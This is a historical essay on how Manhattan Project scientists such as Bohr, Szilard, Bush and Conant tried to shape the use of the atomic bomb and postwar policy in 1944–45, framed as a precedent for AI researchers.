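# Scientists' attempts to shape the use of the atomic bomb in 1945, and what they imply for AI researchers

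## Who ran the Manhattan Project, and what was settled by spring 1945?

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. The Army ran it from 1942, with British and Canadian help, and in August 1945 American aircraft dropped two of its bombs on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. During the preceding year, some of the scientists who had made the weapon possible tried to influence whether, how and with what warning their government would use it. They appealed to heads of government, sat on an official panel, wrote a report and signed petitions, but the government still used the bombs on cities. Some researchers who build artificial intelligence (AI) now want a say over how companies and governments use their systems, so 1945 is an obvious precedent to examine. Most of the scientists spoke up only in the spring and summer of that year, when officials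 had already settled a good deal.

### The letter of 1939

The US government's interest in an atomic bomb began with scientists lobbying for one. In December 1938, two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium nuclei split in two when neutrons strike them, a process called fission. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split more nuclei, and an unchecked chain reaction would cause a huge explosion. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, feared that German scientists would build a fission bomb first, so he helped Albert Einstein draft a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt.

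In *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, Einstein (1939) told Roosevelt that powerful bombs were "conceivable" and that one carried by boat might destroy a whole port, but he doubted that an aircraft could lift it. He asked Roosevelt to name a trusted person who would keep the administration in touch with the physicists and help them find money and uranium. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, presented the letter on 11 October. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, Roosevelt was at first noncommittal and worried about funds, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next morning. On 19 October, Roosevelt (1939), in *President Roosevelt’s response to Dr. Einstein*, told Einstein that he had convened a board to look into uranium.

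Historians at the Nuclear Museum, an American museum of the atomic age, are certain that Szilard and Einstein's letter was vital. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, reports that the government's first outlay, in February 1940, was only $6,000, which suggests a smaller effect. On his account, the turning point for the American effort came in July 1941, when a British group called the MAUD Committee argued that ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry and that could be ready in about two years. The letter led to a committee, but it took the British technical case and then the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor to bring about a crash programme. Szilard and Einstein were also urging a president to do something he had his own reasons to do, which was to acquire the weapon before Hitler did.

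Much of the project's scientific staff joined because of the same fear that had prompted the letter. In a 1995 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Arjun Makhijani names Enrico Fermi, Hans Bethe, Eugene Wigner and James Franck among the émigrés whose overriding reason for joining was to get the bomb before Germany. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the project, told Makhijani that the scientists had never worried about a Japanese bomb.

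### The chain of command

Two administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, presented the physicists' case to the government. In June 1940, Bush got Roosevelt's approval in less than ten minutes for a National Defense Research Committee, which took over uranium research. For security reasons, Bush barred foreign-born scientists from membership, which at first excluded Szilard and Fermi even though the government was paying for their experiments. A year later, Bush took charge of a larger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, and reported directly to the president. Conant, the president of Harvard, ran the research committee under him.

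By the end of 1941, a body officials called the Top Policy Group controlled broad policy. Its members were Bush, Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's chief of staff, General George Marshall. None of them worked in a laboratory. In 1942 Bush arranged for the Army to take over construction, and in September the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had built the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project. A Military Policy Committee, with Bush as chairman and a general and an admiral as members, supervised Groves. Bush hoped this structure would give scientists better access to decisions, but Gosling judges that the Army's arrival had already moved them from a dominant role to a supporting one.

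For the rest of the war, physicists answered to group leaders, group leaders to their laboratory's director, the directors to Groves, Groves to Stimson, and Stimson to the president. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists designed and assembled the bombs. Arthur Compton directed the Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab, at the University of Chicago, the centre for reactor and plutonium research. Ernest Lawrence directed the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley.

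Little information went up this chain of command unless Groves chose to send it. In the Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4*, he recalled that he had seen no point in telling Stimson about technical trouble and had occasionally dealt with Stimson's assistant, Harvey Bundy. He added that nobody in Stimson's position should have let him go "freewheeling" as Stimson did. Groves liked to tell stories in which he ran everything, so the remark should be discounted somewhat, though it broadly fits the formal arrangements.

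The scientists were also a small part of the project's workforce. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, counted about 47,000 operators and 32,000 construction workers at the uranium plants in Tennessee alone, compared with roughly 6,100 employees in total at Los Alamos. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, argues that Groves regarded the scientists' work as one of many crucial components.

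### Compartmentalisation

Groves controlled the project mainly through compartmentalisation, the rule that each person learns only what their job requires. The practice predated him. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, refugee physicists tried in 1939 to persuade their colleagues to stop publishing on fission, and from June 1940 Bush's committee required strict compartmentalisation of its uranium researchers. The purpose was to keep Germany ignorant and, later, to let the Allies use the weapon with maximum surprise. Groves extended the restrictions so that workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors and nobody could travel between sites without his permission, as the Nuclear Museum describes.

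Los Alamos had looser rules inside its fence. Groves wanted to put its scientists in uniform but backed down when many of the people Oppenheimer was trying to hire objected. They could make him yield because they had not yet joined. Oppenheimer also got a weekly colloquium for the scientific staff, although Groves complained that it encouraged too much talk about the whole project. But the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* also records that Groves forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at the Met Lab and at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site, although Los Alamos needed both. From December 1943 censors read personal mail. Edward Condon, one of Oppenheimer's senior administrators, had already resigned in April 1943 over compartmentalisation, according to *Here's your damned organization chart*, a history of the laboratory.

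Despite the system, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, each unaware of the other, passed bomb designs from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. The system was much more effective at preventing ordinary political discussion. A chemist in Chicago with doubts about the bomb's use could not lawfully discuss them with a friend in New Mexico, learn when the first weapon would be ready, or write to a congressman. When Rotblat decided in late 1944 to leave the project, security officers did not let him tell his colleagues why.

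### The end of the German threat

Rotblat left because the original reason for the work had gone. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission, code-named Alsos, found that the German bomb programme had made virtually no progress. Not everyone heard this, and many scientists went on thinking of Germany as the target until it was close to surrender. On 23 April 1945 Groves wrote to Stimson that Germany no longer appeared to have any chance of using an atomic bomb in the war. He saw no prospect of a Japanese bomb either.

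Work did not slow down. Makhijani argues that the project had by then acquired a momentum unrelated to Germany. He points partly to political pressure. The project had secretly consumed enormous sums, and on 3 March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization and later became secretary of state, warned Roosevelt of "relentless investigation and criticism" if it failed. Rotblat recalled that many colleagues were also motivated by simple curiosity about whether the calculations were right, and that most were content to leave decisions about the bomb's use to others.

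### The war against Japan and the briefing of Truman

American bombers were already destroying Japanese cities by spring 1945. They began a series of incendiary raids in March with an attack on Tokyo, and General Curtis LeMay's Twentieth Air Force planned to eliminate every major Japanese city by 1 January 1946, according to the Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*. On 1 April American troops landed on Okinawa, an island south-west of the Japanese mainland, where they fought until late June with heavy casualties. The next step was Operation Olympic, the invasion of Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, which planners expected in November. According to the official history *The Manhattan Project*, Stimson hoped to avoid the invasion either by redefining the terms of surrender or by using the atomic bomb. An official who had accepted the fire raids was unlikely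 to see an atomic attack on a city as a new kind of act, whatever he thought of the weapon.

Preparations to deliver the bomb were also well advanced. The Army Air Forces had formed a special unit of B-29 bombers, the 509th Composite Group. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) reproduces the late February 1945 memorandum about the group's base, the Pacific island of Tinian.

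Roosevelt died on 12 April. His successor, Harry Truman, received his first full briefing on the bomb from Stimson and Groves on 25 April. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, puts the meeting at no more than 45 minutes and doubts that anyone could have digested so much new material in that time. In a three-page paper about the future, Stimson warned that the American monopoly would not last and that without control of the weapon "modern civilization might be completely destroyed". Groves brought 23 pages on the project itself. He expected a uranium bomb to be ready around 1 August, with no full-scale test beforehand. A plutonium bomb, which worked by a different and harder method, would need a test in July, after which he hoped to have one ready to drop every ten days from late August. He treated the bomb's use as an operational matter, writing that the target "is and was always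 expected to be Japan", and his report offered the president no alternative to using it.

The word "always" is doubtful. The earliest evidence Makhijani found that Japan was the target comes from a meeting of the Military Policy Committee on 5 May 1943, whose members favoured a Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific, as the first target. They reasoned that if the bomb failed to explode, the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from it. Makhijani treats this as early, speculative talk. The choice of the B-29, which the Air Force never intended for Europe, also suggests that Japan was the target, but less strongly than it may seem, because the Air Force's commander insisted on an American aircraft in any case. Still, Makhijani found no sign of any plan to drop the bomb on Germany, and Japan was the assumed target well before Germany collapsed. Scientists at the laboratories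 did not know this. Bethe, who had headed the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, said he was amazed when Makhijani showed him the 1943 record.

### The Target Committee

Two days after the briefing, officials set up a Target Committee of officers and scientists to choose cities and methods of attack. It began by considering sixteen areas of Japan, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Target Committee Recommendations*. Its second meeting, on 10 and 11 May, took place in Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos, and he presented the agenda. The mathematician John von Neumann and the British physicist William Penney attended, and Bethe joined for part of the discussion.

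*Summary of Target Committee Meetings* (Derry and Ramsey, 1945) lists three criteria for choosing targets. A target had to be important and lie in a large urban area more than three miles across, be vulnerable to blast, and be unlikely to be attacked by other bombers before August. The committee recommended Kyoto, Hiroshima, Yokohama and the arsenal at Kokura, in that order. It also favoured Kyoto, a city of a million people, because it was an intellectual centre whose inhabitants would better appreciate the weapon's significance. Members wanted the greatest psychological effect on Japan and a first use "sufficiently spectacular" for the world to recognise the weapon's importance. They agreed that any small, strictly military target should lie within a much larger area that blast could damage, in case the bomb missed.

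These criteria ruled out an isolated military base, and nobody brought up an empty site. The agenda included neither a warning to the inhabitants nor a demonstration. Several of the most eminent scientists helped officials plan the attack, working out how to make the bomb most effective against a city, a month before the Met Lab's dissenters finished their report.

### Dates, September 1944 to August 1945

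- September 1944: Roosevelt and Churchill agree at Hyde Park that they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration".
- 30 September 1944: Bush and Conant warn Stimson of an arms race and propose international inspection.
- December 1944: Rotblat leaves the project.
- March 1945: American bombers begin the fire raids on Japan.
- 12 April: Roosevelt dies and Truman becomes president.
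- 25 April: Stimson and Groves brief Truman.
- Early May: Stimson forms the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy; Germany surrenders.
- 10–11 May: the Target Committee meets at Los Alamos.
- 31 May–1 June: the Interim Committee discusses use of the bomb.
- 11 June: Franck's committee at the Met Lab completes the Franck Report.
- 16 June: the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel gives its advice on use.
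- 21 June: the Interim Committee reaffirms its recommendation of an attack without warning.
- 16 July: scientists test a plutonium bomb in New Mexico, which Groves (1945), in *The Test*, calls a success beyond all expectations.
- 17 July: Szilard dates the final text of his petition to Truman; the Allied conference at Potsdam opens.
- 25 July: the War Department orders attacks on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki in the *Memo for General Carl Spaatz* (1945). Kyoto is off the list at Stimson's insistence.
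- 26 July: the Allies call on Japan to surrender in the Potsdam Declaration.
- 6 August: an American bomber destroys Hiroshima.
- 8 August: the Soviet Union declares war on Japan.
- 9 August: a second bomb destroys much of Nagasaki.
- 10 August: Marshall forbids the release of another bomb without Truman's express authority.
- 14 August: Emperor Hirohito accepts the Allied terms.

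## What did Niels Bohr ask of Roosevelt and Churchill?

In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried to persuade Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, to tell the Soviet Union that they were building an atomic bomb. He thought that telling the Soviets before the bomb was ready was the best chance of preventing an arms race after the war. He met each leader once. In September, the two leaders rejected the idea as they understood it and agreed to have Bohr's activities investigated.

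Aaserud (2006), in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, ranks Bohr with Einstein among the physicists of the twentieth century. Early in 1943 Bohr turned down a secret invitation to work in Britain, because he did not believe anyone could build a bomb in time for the war. That September he had to flee German-occupied Denmark. When British officials in London told him how far the project had got, he quickly changed his mind about the timing and began to worry about what would come after the war. He went to America with the British team and spent the first weeks of 1944 at Los Alamos. Meade (2023), in *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, prints a 1964 talk in which Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr's first serious question there was whether the bomb was "really big enough". Bohr apparently meant big enough to make war intolerable.

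### The argument of the memorandum

Bohr made his case most fully in a memorandum to Roosevelt dated 3 July 1944. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) reproduces the memorandum's political passages and parts of a second memorandum, dated 24 March 1945.

Bohr began by arguing that the Anglo-American lead would not last. The project was immense, he said, but smaller than one might have expected, and researchers kept finding easier ways to produce the explosive materials and intensify their effects. By March 1945 he thought that any country with a large industry might soon be able to do the same. Unless governments agreed on some form of control, he wrote, any temporary advantage might be "outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security".

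A government could prepare a bomb in secret, so a promise alone not to build one would be worth little. Control would require states to exchange scientific information and open their industry, and even their military preparations, to one another. In 1945 Bohr added that inspection was technically feasible, because producing the materials took such unusual efforts, and he suggested a standing committee of experts attached to an international security organisation. But he thought no government would expose itself like this without a guarantee of common security in return. The Allies would therefore have to build some trust before they could negotiate about inspectors.

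Bohr thought the bomb itself could give governments a reason to cooperate that they had never had before, because the danger was so great and so obviously shared. This was his answer to the objection that countries that trusted one another enough to accept inspectors would hardly need them. In his view, the project required a new approach to international relations and should also make one easier.

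The plan depended on timing. In 1944 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were still allies, and Bohr expected them to quarrel once they had won. If the United States and Britain, who were ahead, approached the Soviet Union before they had a bomb to threaten it with, the approach might pass for friendly advice. If they waited until their preparations were far advanced, he warned in 1945, it would look like "an attempt at coercion in which no great nation can be expected to acquiesce". They also had only one chance to make the offer, since they had to volunteer the secret before it came out.

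Bohr also thought that asking would carry little risk. The first conversation could leave out how to make a bomb and only ask each partner what attitude it would take if the possibilities that physicists everywhere already knew in outline came true. Scientists who had been friends before the war could make the preliminary contact without committing anyone. Even a bad answer would be useful, because a government could judge the others' sincerity only by asking what concessions they would make.

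Bohr did not name the Soviet Union in any of these passages, though Oppenheimer had no doubt that Bohr was thinking of it. He also did not ask Roosevelt to stop the work or to promise not to use the weapon, and he wrote that his initiative would not interfere with the project's "immediate military objectives". In 1950 he recalled urging that cooperation begin before there could be any question of using the bomb, a stronger position than he took in writing in 1944.

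According to both Aaserud and Oppenheimer, Bohr wanted the Allies to tell Stalin that the project existed and to start talking about the future. Full cooperation in science and industry would come later, in a world with safeguards. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, merges these two stages by describing Bohr as urging the Allies to share the technology openly with all nations.

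### Anderson, Frankfurter and the meeting with Churchill

Bohr worked entirely through private conversations. In London he won over Sir John Anderson, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who oversaw the British bomb project, code-named Tube Alloys. Anderson and Lord Halifax, the British ambassador in Washington, sympathised with Bohr but thought it was the wrong time to back him officially. They advised him privately and agreed that he should talk to Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who was close to Roosevelt.

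Bohr had to persuade both leaders. In their secret agreement on the bomb in August 1943 (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*), Roosevelt and Churchill each promised not to give third parties any information about the project without the other's consent. Roosevelt would have broken that promise if he had told Stalin without Churchill's approval.

Early in 1944 Frankfurter took Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt. He reported that the president was impressed and encouraged Bohr to tell Churchill that Roosevelt wanted to discuss the matter. When Bohr returned to England in April, a letter from Moscow was waiting, in which Peter Kapitza invited him to the Soviet Union. Kapitza was a Russian physicist who had spent thirteen years in Cambridge before the Soviet authorities stopped him from going back. Bohr and the British Secret Service agreed that the letter might be a veiled invitation to join a Soviet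 bomb project, and they worked closely on a friendly refusal.

Anderson had meanwhile asked Churchill to let others in the government discuss the future of atomic energy, and Churchill had disliked the suggestion. Bohr got his meeting with Churchill only with the help of several influential people, including Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, and Sir Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society. Dale wrote to Cherwell that Bohr's "mild, philosophical vagueness of expression, and his inarticulate whisper" might prevent a desperately preoccupied prime minister from understanding him.

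Bohr met Churchill on 16 May 1944, three weeks before the Allied landings in Normandy. According to Oppenheimer's account in The New York Review of Books, Churchill and Cherwell bickered with each other and Bohr could hardly speak.

Six days later Bohr tried to repair the damage with a letter. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, Bohr (1944) compared the physicists' work with alchemy and with reactions inside the stars, and did not reach the question of a future competition over the weapon until well past the middle. He made no proposal and did not mention the Soviet Union. He wrote that the responsibility lay with the statesmen alone and that the technical facts might "perhaps influence" their judgement. The only pointed passage relayed Frankfurter's message that Roosevelt saw both "grave dangers" and "unique opportunities" in the project and hoped to deal with them together with Churchill. Oppenheimer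 knew of no reply.

### Roosevelt and the Hyde Park aide-mémoire

Roosevelt gave Bohr a much better reception. Frankfurter passed on the memorandum, and Bohr and Roosevelt had a long talk on 26 August. According to Aaserud, Roosevelt expressed strong appreciation of Bohr's ideas and promised to raise them with Churchill at their next meeting, in Quebec. Bohr was greatly encouraged, and afterwards sent a further note suggesting that scientists of different countries, who had been close, could help to prepare the ground. Oppenheimer thought that the note "may have had unhappy consequences". An offer to use old friendships with Russian physicists would have alarmed anyone who was worried about leaks.

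After the Quebec conference, Roosevelt and Churchill discussed the bomb at Roosevelt's home at Hyde Park, New York, and initialled an aide-mémoire, a short written record of what they had agreed. It bears the date 18 September, but a note in the margin corrects this to the 19th. The text in the Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) has three points:

1. The two leaders did not accept "the suggestion that the world should be informed" about the project with a view to an international agreement, and they wanted the utmost secrecy to continue. When a bomb was available, "it might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese", whom they would warn that the bombardment would go on until they surrendered.
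2. The United States and Britain would continue their full collaboration, for both military and commercial purposes, after the defeat of Japan, unless they ended it by joint agreement.
3. Officials should make enquiries about Bohr and ensure that he was "responsible for no leakage of information particularly to the Russians".

Bohr wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to speak to Stalin privately. He would have told the public only once the governments had come to an understanding and a bomb existed. Oppenheimer concluded that when Roosevelt and Churchill refused to tell the world about the bomb, they were turning down something Bohr had not asked for.

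The wording on Japan left the decision open. The leaders seem to have had in mind a warning that would follow a first attack and threaten more, rather than a warning to the people of the first city. Roosevelt was still undecided a few days later, on 22 September, when he asked Bush whether they should use the bomb on the Japanese or only threaten them with it after a full-scale test in the United States. Bush replied that they could put off the question for quite a time, and Roosevelt agreed. Bush recorded the exchange the next day in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944, Atomic Archive).

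Roosevelt did not share the agreement widely. After he died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text, and Stimson had to ask the British for a copy before the Potsdam conference. Churchill enclosed a photograph of the text with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

Churchill wanted to do more than make enquiries. He wrote to Cherwell that Bohr "ought to be confined", or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

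### Why they refused

Churchill's aims are probably the main explanation. Graham Farmelo, who wrote a book about Churchill and the bomb, notes that the Americans had tried to end nuclear collaboration and that the 1943 agreement got British scientists back into the Manhattan Project. At Hyde Park Churchill secured a promise that the partnership would outlast the war. Sharing the secret with Stalin would have made that partnership less valuable to Britain. Churchill may even have taken Bohr's message from Washington as a complaint about the existing arrangements, judging by Bohr's anxious denial in his letter that he had meant it as one.

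Bohr was hard to follow. Groves once accompanied him on the train to New Mexico, and the next morning Oppenheimer saw the general limping and asked what had happened. Groves answered, "I have been listening to Bohr." But a clearer speaker would probably not have done better with Churchill. Anderson, a senior minister who understood the idea and had already pressed for a wider discussion, could not persuade Churchill either.

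Bohr's lack of clarity may have done more harm in Washington. On 22 September Roosevelt called in Bush and Cherwell to ask about him. Bush (1944), in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, noted his impression that Bohr favoured immediate disclosure, threatening Germany with the bomb, and keeping the peace after the war through British and American control of the weapon. The last is nearly the opposite of what Bohr had written. Cherwell, who had attended the meeting in May, evidently left Bush with this impression.

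Bush, the president's chief scientific adviser, held a view close to Bohr's real one. His *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), from the Atomic Archive, records what he told Stimson on 25 September. He said that if Britain and America agreed to keep the bomb to themselves, they might provoke Russia into an extraordinary secret effort, leading to a clash in perhaps twenty years. He thought that complete scientific exchange among all countries would reduce the danger, and that officials should explore an international agreement. Bush could have been a powerful ally for Bohr, but he seems not to have known that they agreed.

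Roosevelt's behaviour is harder to explain. He encouraged Bohr in August and initialled the aide-mémoire in September, but within days he told Bush that he was very disturbed about security and wanted to know whether Bohr was trusted. Bush also gathered that Roosevelt had claimed to know nothing about the project when Frankfurter brought it up, which is hard to reconcile with Frankfurter's account that the president was impressed. Roosevelt may have tended to agree with whoever he was talking to. Stimson complained to Bush at the time that the president went ahead with negotiations alone and that it was very hard to get his serious attention.

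It is also possible that Roosevelt had preferred a partnership with Britain all along and was only being polite to a famous guest. Bush found that he strongly favoured complete exchange with the British after the war and believed the British Empire had to be kept strong. Farmelo, in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb*, writes that neither leader took Bohr's views seriously. The surviving evidence cannot settle this. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reports that the American editors found only a small set of official papers on the Hyde Park talks, so nobody knows whether Roosevelt presented Bohr's case at all.

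Suspicion of Bohr only partly explains why his appeal failed. Aaserud traces it to his contact with Kapitza and, to a lesser extent, to his conversation with Frankfurter, who had no formal clearance to hear about the bomb. Soviet interest in Bohr was real, and Physics World's *Secret files reveal plan to kidnap Bohr* describes British documents about a Russian plan to abduct him in late 1945. But British intelligence had helped him answer Kapitza, and Churchill had already dismissed him in May 1944. Cherwell and Bush vouched for him at the White House, and the next day Groves and Bush agreed that he was unlikely to give away the more secret parts of the project.

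Because of the suspicion, Bohr had no further communication with Roosevelt and never managed to see Stimson, even though his friends cleared his name. Byers relates that when Einstein proposed that the two of them inform leading scientists they knew in key countries, Bohr refused because of wartime security restrictions. He wrote his second memorandum instead, but Oppenheimer did not know whether Roosevelt ever read it. When Roosevelt died, Halifax and Frankfurter were walking in the park beside the White House, talking about Bohr's ideas.

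### Would telling Stalin have helped?

Stalin already knew about the project. Klaus Fuchs had begun passing information to Soviet intelligence in 1941, while still on the British programme. The Soviet Union also started its own bomb project during the war, which David Holloway, an expert on the Soviet programme, discusses in an interview for the Nuclear Museum.

This badly weakens the case for secrecy. Roosevelt and Churchill were hiding the project's existence from Stalin, who already knew about it. They had officials watch Bohr, who was not leaking information, while Fuchs was. Their silence also gave Stalin evidence that his allies were keeping a weapon from him.

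But the spying also weakens Bohr's case. He thought disclosure would inspire confidence, but Stalin would have learned little from it and might have suspected that his allies were telling him only because they had found his spies. A defender of Bohr can reply that the spying could have made disclosure more convincing, because Stalin could have checked what his allies told him against what he already knew. Even if he had believed that the Americans were being honest about their project, he could still have refused to let foreigners inspect Soviet factories.

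The Allies would have lost little by telling Stalin, but the agreement Bohr hoped for would have required Stalin to open up a closed society, which Bohr knew would be very hard for the Soviet government. He hoped that the offer of cooperation in science and industry, from allies who recognised what the Soviet Union had suffered in the war, might change the whole character of its policy. Oppenheimer, who admired Bohr, said in 1964 that he knew of nothing in Stalin's behaviour that gave "any shred of hope on that score". But he thought the United States should have tried anyway, partly because doing so might have cured Americans of their delusions about secrecy, as his talk in Meade shows.

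Some historians are more hopeful. Farmelo credits Bohr with being the first to see clearly that building the bomb without informing the Soviet Union would almost certainly lead to an arms race. In *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, Chace (1996) discusses a later plan for international control, which Dean Acheson of the State Department promoted in 1946, and suggests that there might have been no Cold War if it had succeeded. He attributes its failure to rising tension as memories of the wartime alliance faded, which is close to what Bohr had predicted for a late offer. However, Chace's claim about what success would have brought does not show that Stalin would have accepted an earlier proposal.

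Holloway's evidence partly supports and partly weakens Bohr's case. In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, he explains that Stalin and the Soviet leadership saw the bombing of Hiroshima as directed against them. If so, the way the Americans revealed the weapon did harm, as Bohr had feared. But if Stalin saw an attack on Japan as a move against him, he might also have taken a confidential disclosure of the bomb as a threat.

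We can't tell from the postwar negotiations whether Bohr's proposal would have worked. When Byrnes, by then secretary of state, raised international control in Moscow in late 1945, the Russians were much less eager to discuss it than he was, Oppenheimer recalled. They agreed to a United Nations commission, but by 1950 the talks had produced no agreement. However, Truman had told Stalin at Potsdam only that he had a powerful new weapon, and the Americans had since destroyed two cities with it. Bohr would have expected Soviet reluctance in those circumstances, and so would anyone who thought Stalin was always going to build a bomb.

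Approaching the Soviet Union in 1944 would probably not have stopped its bomb project, which was already under way. Bohr's argument that the Allies should try anyway was stronger, because Soviet spies had already taken much of what the secrecy was supposed to protect.

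## What did other scientists try before June 1945?

Other scientists besides Bohr worried in 1944 about an arms race after the war. Bush and Conant raised the problem as advisers inside the government, Szilard tried to reach the president from outside the chain of command, and Rotblat resigned. None of them had been officially asked how to use the bomb, because the government did not put that question to a committee until the end of May 1945.

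### Bush and Conant's memorandum

Gosling reports that Bush and Conant approached Stimson on 19 September 1944 about the need to release selected information on the project. They did not know what Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed at Hyde Park. Roosevelt showed the aide-mémoire to none of his advisers, according to the Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI). Bush learned something of the Hyde Park talks when Roosevelt called him in on 22 September. He complained to Stimson that the president had negotiated with Churchill about the postwar years while Cherwell was the only technical adviser present, according to Bush's memorandum in the Atomic Archive. He thought Roosevelt had considered the matter "only part way through".

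On 30 September, Bush and Conant set out their own policy in a memorandum to Stimson. They warned that hydrogen bombs might be far more powerful than the weapons under construction, and that any country with good scientific and technical resources could catch up with the United States in three or four years. Secrecy would therefore protect the American lead only briefly, and it might provoke an arms race. They wanted the government, once it had demonstrated a bomb, to publish the project's history and the basic science but withhold the manufacturing and military details. An international office would then circulate all scientific information in the field, and its staff would have access to laboratories and military establishments in every country. Burr notes that the historians Martin Sherwin and James Hershberg trace the memorandum to Bush and Conant's alarm at Roosevelt's "cavalier" belief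 that Britain and America could keep a monopoly.

This was close to Bohr's programme, except that Bush and Conant would have waited until the bomb had gone off. They discussed its use only briefly, writing that the first demonstration might take place over enemy territory or in the United States, followed by a notice to Japan that more bombs would fall on its mainland unless it surrendered. Stimson therefore had a written suggestion of a demonstration more than eight months before the Franck Report, although Bush and Conant offered it mainly as the moment to end secrecy.

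Over the following months they pressed Stimson to set up an advisory committee on postwar policy. He discussed future control of the bomb with Roosevelt on 15 March 1945, but Roosevelt died without settling anything. Stimson's April briefing paper for Truman, *Memorandum discussed with the President* (Stimson, 1945), suggests that he had absorbed their argument. He warned that the US monopoly would end, partly because many scientists in many countries already knew pieces of the process. When he discussed the paper with Truman, he also proposed a select committee. Truman approved what became the Interim Committee early in May, and Bush and Conant both sat on it.

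They had secured a committee, which no other scientist managed before June, but not the policy they wanted. According to Burr's summary of Stimson's diary, Stimson told an assistant on 14 May that the United States held a "royal straight flush" in its dealings with Moscow. The next day he called the bomb a "master card". Stimson accepted that the American monopoly would end but still wanted to get something for it while it lasted.

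### The Jeffries Report

Scientists at the Met Lab had more time to think about the future than those at Los Alamos, because they had solved most of their main technical problems by 1944. John Simpson, a young physicist there, recalled that he and others held seminars on the consequences of nuclear energy. According to Byers, they did so despite Army orders to meet only in twos and threes. Simpson did not know then that Szilard, Franck and other senior scientists were discussing the same questions.

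Arthur Compton made some of this discussion official by having Zay Jeffries, a General Electric metallurgist who advised the laboratory, chair a committee on the future of the field. Its members included Fermi and Franck. Their report, *Prospectus on Nucleonics*, dated 18 November 1944 and usually called the Jeffries Report, dealt mostly with postwar research, industry and medicine. A late section on politics warned that other countries could build atomic weapons, that an aggressor might strike without warning, and that technical superiority alone would not protect the United States. The report called for an international administration with police powers to control atomic energy.

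"Prospectus on Nucleonics" made no recommendation about using the bomb against Japan. Compton had asked the Jeffries committee about the postwar period, and Germany was still fighting. Someone could also accept all of the paper's political section and still favour dropping the bomb on a city. Fermi, a member of the committee, did roughly that. In June 1945 he was on the panel that found no acceptable alternative to military use, five days after Franck's committee had argued against a surprise attack.

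### Szilard's memorandum

Szilard had earlier wanted the United States to use the bomb. In January 1944 he wrote to Bush urging him to speed up the work. According to OSTI's profile of him, he argued that unless atomic weapons were used in the war, the public would not grasp their power and would not make the sacrifices peace required. In his notes for a meeting the next month, *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944), he complained that the United States had presumably lost its early lead because administrators had the wrong attitude to scientists.

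By the spring of 1945 Germany was nearly beaten, and Szilard began to ask what the project was for. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled that he saw no sign of serious high-level discussion and no point in raising the matter with Groves, Conant or Bush. But Bush and Conant had already told Stimson much of what Szilard wanted to tell Roosevelt. Compartmentalisation had kept Szilard from learning that he had allies, as it had kept Bush from understanding Bohr.

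Szilard decided to write to the president and asked Einstein for an introduction, but secrecy prevented him from telling Einstein what the trouble was. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 3/25/45*, Einstein vouched for Szilard while admitting that he did not know the substance of Szilard's recommendations. He said only that Szilard was greatly concerned about the lack of contact between the scientists and the Cabinet members who made policy.

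In his enclosure, Szilard argued that the bomb would weaken the United States. He estimated that a country might accumulate bombs equivalent to ten million tons of TNT within six years, for about $500 million. A one-ton bomb might destroy ten square miles. Thirty million Americans lived in cities of more than 250,000 people, which made the country unusually vulnerable to a single sudden attack. He feared that an American "demonstration" of the bomb, by which he meant any first use, would set off a race with Russia.

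He then listed questions for the government to decide. Should it try to avoid a race? Could it devise controls tight enough to rely on that Russia and Britain might also accept? Would Russia cooperate more if the United States first built up an overwhelming superiority in production? Should the United States delay using the bomb against Japan until it was in a better position to negotiate? Szilard did not answer the last question. He asked for a small Cabinet committee to which scientists could put their views, a request much like the one Bush and Conant were making.

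A longer memorandum by Szilard discussed international control in more detail. The excerpts he published with *To Stalin* in 1947 describe a system in which foreign agents could move freely around Russia, recruit Russian informants and enter every factory. Russians would have the same rights in America, and any country that obstructed inspection would in effect be declaring war. Szilard assumed that the United States would use the bomb on Japan and thought the best time to approach the Russians would be immediately afterwards, so he doesn't seem to have firmly decided at that point that the bomb must not be used. The 1947 headnote dates the memorandum to March, but the library record for *Atomic bombs and the postwar position of the United States* gives 15 April.

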